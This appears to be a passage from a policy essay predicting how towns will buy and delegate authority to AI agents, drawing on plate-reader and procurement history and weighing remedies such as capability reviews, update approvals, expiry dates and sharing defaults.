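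| Connecticut's 2023 law | Covered for state agencies | Covered for state agencies once they list it |

State rules on AI differ in which governments they cover. Connecticut requires its state agencies to publish an inventory of the AI systems they use, including free ones, and to assess the systems' effects. California's 2024 purchasing guidelines for state agencies cover both AI that an agency sets out to buy and AI that comes as part of another purchase. Neither the Connecticut law nor the California guidelines cover towns. Texas passed a law in 2025 that extends ethical standards for AI to local governments, with stricter standards for systems that make or control important decisions about people. In most other states, a town that accepts OpenAI's free licenses this winter will be subject only to any rules it has written itself.

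## What does the record predict for AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

A town that accepts free AI licenses this winter is in roughly the same position as Bel Aire in May 2023. It has a cheap offer and does not know how many other towns will accept the same one. The earlier cases suggest five predictions about agents, each of which could turn out to be wrong by the end of 2029. The percentages are judgments based on a handful of cases, and someone else could reasonably set any of them ten or fifteen points higher or lower.

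| Prediction | Main case behind it | Result that would refute it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases cluster just below approval thresholds | Knox County's camera orders of $24,990 | The number of orders falls smoothly across the threshold | 75% |
| More agents arrive through existing contracts than through new tenders | Flock's FreeForm search tool | At least as many agents trace back to a new tender | 90% |
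| Small institutions adopt sooner than they did with equipment bought outright | Plate readers before Flock | Under 10% of the smallest cities use agents when 80% of the largest do | 70% |
| Binding rules on linked records follow harm from linked use | Florida's ban on state highways | Most states with such rules passed them before any official finding of harm | 55% |
| Institutions that drop an agent usually replace it | The Food and Drug Administration's move from Claude to Gemini | At least half have no replacement a year later | 60% |

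A low price alone is not evidence of clustering. If ten seats cost $1,800 a year and the threshold is $50,000, the order falls far below the threshold whatever the buyer intends. Many orders at $48,000 or $49,000 would be much stronger evidence. Researchers could express each order as a percentage of the buyer's own threshold and compare neighboring bands. Suppose 240 orders fall between 80% and 90% of the threshold and 160 between 110% and 120%. A smooth decline would put about 213 in the band just below the threshold and 187 in the band just above it. If the observed counts in those two bands were 320 and 80, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

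Usage pricing should make contracts cluster more sharply just below procurement thresholds, because the buyer of a metered service has to set a spending ceiling, and $49,500 is an easy choice under a $50,000 threshold. Sellers also like prices just under round numbers, which could produce the same cluster, so the comparison needs cities with different thresholds. If buyers are responding to the rule, the excess at $49,500 should disappear in cities where the threshold is $100,000.

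The safest prediction is that agents will arrive through existing contracts. Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not develop AI themselves, so they depend on vendors, and the vendors they know best already run their records. Britain looks similar. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of British local authorities, puts Microsoft's contracts at more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times the total for Palantir, the next largest supplier. One participant described councils as "at the mercy of vendors". But council staff complained that suppliers were slow to add the specialized AI features they asked for, so existing contracts may bring general office agents long before a good agent for housing or social care.

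An auditor could test this prediction by listing every agent in use at a random sample of agencies and finding the document that authorized each one. Cities hold tenders for only some of their software, so the prediction is almost too easy to satisfy. A harder test would check whether agents arrive through existing contracts more often than other new software does.

The benchmark for small institutions is the gap in plate reader adoption in 2013, when 79% of the largest police departments had them and only 8% of the smallest did. The gap should be narrower for agents because they need no minimum order. However, employees of smaller cities told Johnson and colleagues that they felt overwhelmed by the hype around generative AI, and they were less likely to know where to get help. As with stun guns, a narrower gap would be stronger evidence for the effect of low first bills than for the effect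 of subscriptions.

States have not always waited for a scandal before passing binding rules. Florida acted after the plate-reader scandals, but California, Illinois and Virginia had restricted sharing before the reports about immigration searches. Legislators had known about plate readers for years by then. They have much less experience with AI agents that search several agencies' records at once, and this is the main reason to expect them to act later on agents. The plate-reader harms that moved people were also easy to understand. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an internal investigation found that an officer had used Flock more than forty times to track a former domestic partner, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). A harmful link between a school database and a benefits database might take much longer to find.

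Plate reader cancellations are evidence against the prediction about replacements. The Institute for Justice listed 284 local governments that had canceled contracts by October 22, 2026, leaving out any that had only paused or changed provider. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, counted at least six cities that switched to Axon that summer. Even if ten times as many had switched, cancellations would still be far more common. Removal is the usual outcome so far, though some of the 284 may buy from another company later.

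Agents may be harder to drop than earlier tools because they can replace staff. A police department that turns off its cameras still has its officers. But if a permit office gives its inbox to an agent and leaves two clerks' jobs unfilled, it can't drop the agent without hiring, and switching to a rival's agent will probably be cheaper than hiring. Los Angeles Unified's chatbot is a counterexample, since it disappeared when its maker collapsed.

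Changing vendors can also restrict how data is kept and used. Denver's contract with Axon cut data retention from 30 days to 21, required an audit trail for every search and gave the city no access to a vendor-run national database, according to Breached.company, a website on data security. Researchers should therefore record the vendor, the function and data sharing separately.

### Where agents are unlike cameras

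Metered bills are harder to predict than a fixed fee per camera, but growing use can push spending past a threshold that requires new approval, which would weaken the claim's first link. Whether this happens depends partly on the price of AI. If that price halves each year while a city doubles the work it gives to agents, spending stays flat. After three years the agents do eight times as much work, but spending has not risen enough to send the purchase back to the council.

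Tyler's customers, who took years to move to the cloud, are a better guide to how agencies will adopt AI agents than Flock's customers are. A camera starts recording once a contractor has put it on a pole, but an agent can do little until someone connects it to the permit or payroll system, decides what it may change, and reorganizes the office's work around it. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), a study of two Brazilian government cases, identifies lack of training as the main obstacle. It also describes how an office in Brazil's Federal District loaded six laws, decrees and ordinances for a single procurement assistant. Somebody has to replace these documents when the rules change.

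Agents are also much harder to see than plate readers. The law professor Andrew Ferguson thinks systems that combine several kinds of police data threaten privacy far more than plate readers alone, yet they have drawn almost no large protests, WNYC reports. An agent runs inside a city's software, so residents can't photograph it or cover it with a trash bag as they can a camera on a pole. If an agent refuses someone a permit, the letter may look exactly like one from a clerk. Opposition to agents could therefore start later than opposition to Flock did, and may depend on auditors or employees speaking up.

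A council that approves a plate reader knows roughly what the device is for, but an AI agent's uses are not fixed when it is approved. An employee can create a new use by typing an instruction, so an agent that summarizes meeting minutes in March can screen benefit applications in June, with no new product for anyone to approve. This makes agents harder to review than Flock's platform, for which the Berkeley Police Accountability Board could identify four separate uses.

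The models behind agents also change within months. If a city tests an agent in spring and votes on it in autumn, the vendor may already have replaced the model that the city tested. The new model may no longer make the errors that worried the council, but it may also be able to do things that nobody considered when the city gave the old one access to its files.

The most important difference is that agents may have weak network effects. An agent in Fulton's city hall works no better because Bel Aire has one. In the thousand-town example, if shared data is worth nothing and one town's purchase doesn't harm the others, each council only has to compare its own $60,000 benefit with its own $50,000 cost, and their separate decisions produce the right result for everyone.

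Agents on those terms could spread to every town in the country without skipping any decision that needed to be made collectively. That changes if they can search other agencies' records or share information. An agent that checks a benefit applicant against the files of fifty counties would have much the same effect as network search, even if every county had bought its own agent for a different purpose.

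### Buying, routine use and delegated authority

A more general objection is that purchases may not matter much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than technical progress will. They still expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. In their example from medicine, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Union agreements, appeal rights and old records systems that few people understand can cause similar delays in a city hall.

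The idea builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor separated the invention of AI methods, the development of products and their adoption, and expected each to move at its own speed. For public institutions, it helps to divide adoption further:

- Buying means that an institution has a contract or an account.
- Routine use means that employees rely on the product for their ordinary work.
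- Delegated authority means that an agent may change a record, spend money or affect someone's rights without an employee approving each action.

The pricing argument explains much about why institutions buy AI but much less about routine use, since employees of Britain's Department for Business and Trade used Copilot only about once a day even though it cost them nothing. Training and habit probably matter more than price there. How much authority institutions delegate to an agent depends mainly on how often it makes mistakes, whether the law requires a human decision and who takes the blame for a bad one. They will probably delegate first in work that is easy to check, such as whether an application is complete. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like that and on open-ended ones.

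Price can still affect delegation through the cost of checking. Suppose an agent costs $2 per request and an employee who earns $40 an hour spends three minutes reviewing each result. The review also costs $2, so dropping it would halve the total cost. If the agent's price falls to 20 cents, the review accounts for more than 90% of the total. Cheaper agents could therefore put more pressure on managers to remove the human check, even though the lower price leaves more money to pay for it.

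If organizational change is slow, legislators have some time to act between the day an institution buys an agent and the day it lets the agent act alone. The plate-reader cases suggest that they could easily miss this opportunity, because delegation may not involve a purchase, only an administrator changing the agent's permissions in a settings menu. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) reports that even when public buyers specify how people and an AI system should interact, they leave decisions about how the system should act to the supplier. The supplier could therefore make the most important decision about an agent when it chooses the default settings.

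Small institutions will probably get agents sooner than they got plate readers, but the chance that they will also delegate authority to them sooner is lower, perhaps 35%. A town with one IT employee can open an account in an afternoon, but connecting an agent safely to the town's tax records is much harder.

### When is a purchase also a policy?

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that governments often make policy when they buy software, usually without noticing. Their first example is COMPAS, a program Wisconsin used to estimate whether defendants would commit further crimes. Eric Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing. The state said the program assessed men and women in the same way, then compared each person with others of the same gender. No court, including the Wisconsin Supreme Court, could establish how the program used gender. The state appears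 to have left that choice to the vendor.

Purchasing rules were unlikely to catch this, because they are meant to ensure a good price and fair treatment of bidders. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. By contrast, an agency making policy is generally expected by law to consult experts, hear from the public and give reasons that a court can review. Mulligan and Bamberger would apply those expectations to design choices that limit what officials can decide later and that rest on value judgments settled by neither the statute nor technical knowledge.

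American courts have for decades required agencies to seek public comment on some numerical rules. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), a federal appeals court held that the public should have had a chance to comment on a formula for how long prisoners would serve. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), another rejected an eight-foot minimum for fences around dangerous animals because the department had set it in an internal memo. A cutoff that classifies a defendant as "high risk" works much like the parole formula. So does an instruction for an AI agent to reject any application without a second proof of address, though the person who writes it may think of it as setting up software.

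For systems that raise policy questions, Mulligan and Bamberger recommend shared teams of technical experts, published impact assessments and "contestable" design, which shows employees the important settings and lets them question the results. They accept that internal uses, such as managing supplies, often raise no policy question, so most office software would not need these measures.

Radiologists who used software to read mammograms looked closely at the images it marked as suspicious and caught many of its false alarms. They seldom looked as closely at images it marked as normal, so they missed nearly all the cancers that the software had missed. A city that asks employees to review only the cases an AI agent flags would have the same problem.

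The proposal has difficulties. Its legal argument relies mostly on federal administrative law, which doesn't govern town councils. Mulligan and Bamberger held up two federal teams as models, but in 2025 the Trump administration closed one, 18F, and turned the other, the US Digital Service, into the home of its Department of Government Efficiency. Review bodies can also lack basic information. New York City set up a task force to recommend how to review its automated systems, but two members testified in April 2019 that the city had not identified a single system to them.

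### Remedies and the links they would break

No single reform would break every link in the claim. The table matches five remedies to the part of the process each would change.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review based on capability | A low price would no longer let a powerful tool avoid approval | Staff time and delay |
| Approval of major updates | New functions could not arrive under an old approval | Slower improvements |
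| Expiry dates that force a vote | An early purchase could not continue by default | Repeated work and uncertainty for staff |
| Sharing off by default | Separate purchases would not automatically combine | Lost benefits from shared records |
| Joint state review | Someone would answer for the combined system within the state | Queues, and mistakes that affect every town |

None of these directly limits how quickly towns buy, although any review will slow them down.

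A rule could require a capability review for any product, even a free one, that can change an official record, search records that another public body collected, or decide or recommend something about a particular person. Surveillance ordinances already work on this principle, but an ordinance written for cameras may not cover an agent that handles housing applications.

Asking those questions first would also save time. Suppose a city receives 300 requests for AI tools a year and spends ten hours reviewing each, for a total of 3,000 hours. If it instead screened each request for half an hour and spent 40 hours reviewing each of the 30 tools most likely to cause harm, the total would fall to 1,350 hours. Those 30 tools would also get four times as much review time.

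The reviewers need enough authority and time to influence a purchase. An IT director whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca worked for a city that had made AI reviews a required step for approval. She refused to buy a product after its vendor claimed that basic performance information was "proprietary". In other cities, purchases went ahead despite reviewers' concerns. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board received Flock's proposed agreement on March 10, 2026, eight days before the date on the board's recommendations, and could review it only briefly.

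A city can use the original contract to set rules for later changes to an AI system. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) sets out minimum terms for AI in public spaces, including a log of updates, conditions for pausing the system or returning to an earlier version, and new approval whenever its scope changes. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that contracts also list forbidden uses, such as turning a tool for evaluating public spaces into one for punishing people without explicit due process.

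For agents, the hard part is deciding which updates are major. If every new model needed a council vote, the council would fall behind. A workable rule might require approval when an agent gains a new permission, a new source of records or a new kind of decision. A new model with the same permissions would only have to go through the city's tests again, and urgent security fixes could go ahead at once.

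It is unclear how well such terms work. Giulia Cusenza has studied published state contracts for AI to see whether they deliver the governance that scholars expect of them. She calls this question "largely overlooked" in her abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025). A small city may not get the terms at all. One city that Johnson and colleagues studied discovered that its contract entitled it to only five phone calls for support.

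Expiry dates are simpler, as long as the service stops unless elected members vote to continue it. Troy's contract had an end date but renewed automatically. Seattle's park cameras had a fixed trial period and an independent evaluation, and the city removed them. But employees may hesitate to reorganize their work around a service that could end in a year. If dozens of renewals come up every month, councils may also start approving them in bulk, as Salina did with its consent agenda.

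Of the remedies, turning sharing off by default most directly keeps local purchases from creating a national capability. But that setting alone would not have protected Mountain View, where Flock turned on nationwide search even though it was supposed to be off. The city would also have needed a log it could check and a penalty like the one Denver later negotiated.

Turning off sharing can also be a mistake. In the thousand-town example, suppose all the harm to other towns comes from sharing. If the shared data is worthless to police, turning off sharing makes each town $19,980 better off. If each other town's data is worth $30 to them, turning off sharing makes each town $9,990 worse off. A default of no sharing is useful because it requires someone to argue for a connection before it is made, but officials should be willing to approve a good one.

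Few small towns can evaluate an agent. If a thousand of them each spent 40 hours reviewing the same product, they would spend 40,000 hours in total. A joint state review could reduce that to 6,000, with 2,000 hours for a state team and four for each town to consider its own use. Towns would still decide whether to buy, and an accountable state body would decide whether and how their agents could exchange records.

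The American system for allocating donated organs shows that separate institutions can share software under collective rules. Many hospitals take part in one national network, whose expert committees develop the allocation policies, as Mulligan and Bamberger describe. The network publishes the factors and weights, and the federal health secretary must approve a policy before it becomes enforceable. But the new kidney allocation rules that took effect in December 2014 required about ten years of work, much longer than the useful life of an AI model.

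A state review could also speed up the spread of agents, since vendors would advertise the approval and town councils might stop asking their own questions. Records that cross state lines would still need a federal rule or an agreement between states.

Even a review that works well delays any savings from an agent. Suppose an agent would save 100 employees ten minutes a day. A six-month review would postpone about 2,100 hours of savings, worth roughly $83,000 at $40 an hour. If the agent might cause $1 million of harm, the review would need at least a one-in-twelve chance of preventing it to justify the delay, before counting the cost of the reviewers' time.

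Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, a city should probably spend an hour reviewing a tool that drafts meeting minutes and several months reviewing an agent that can stop someone's benefits.
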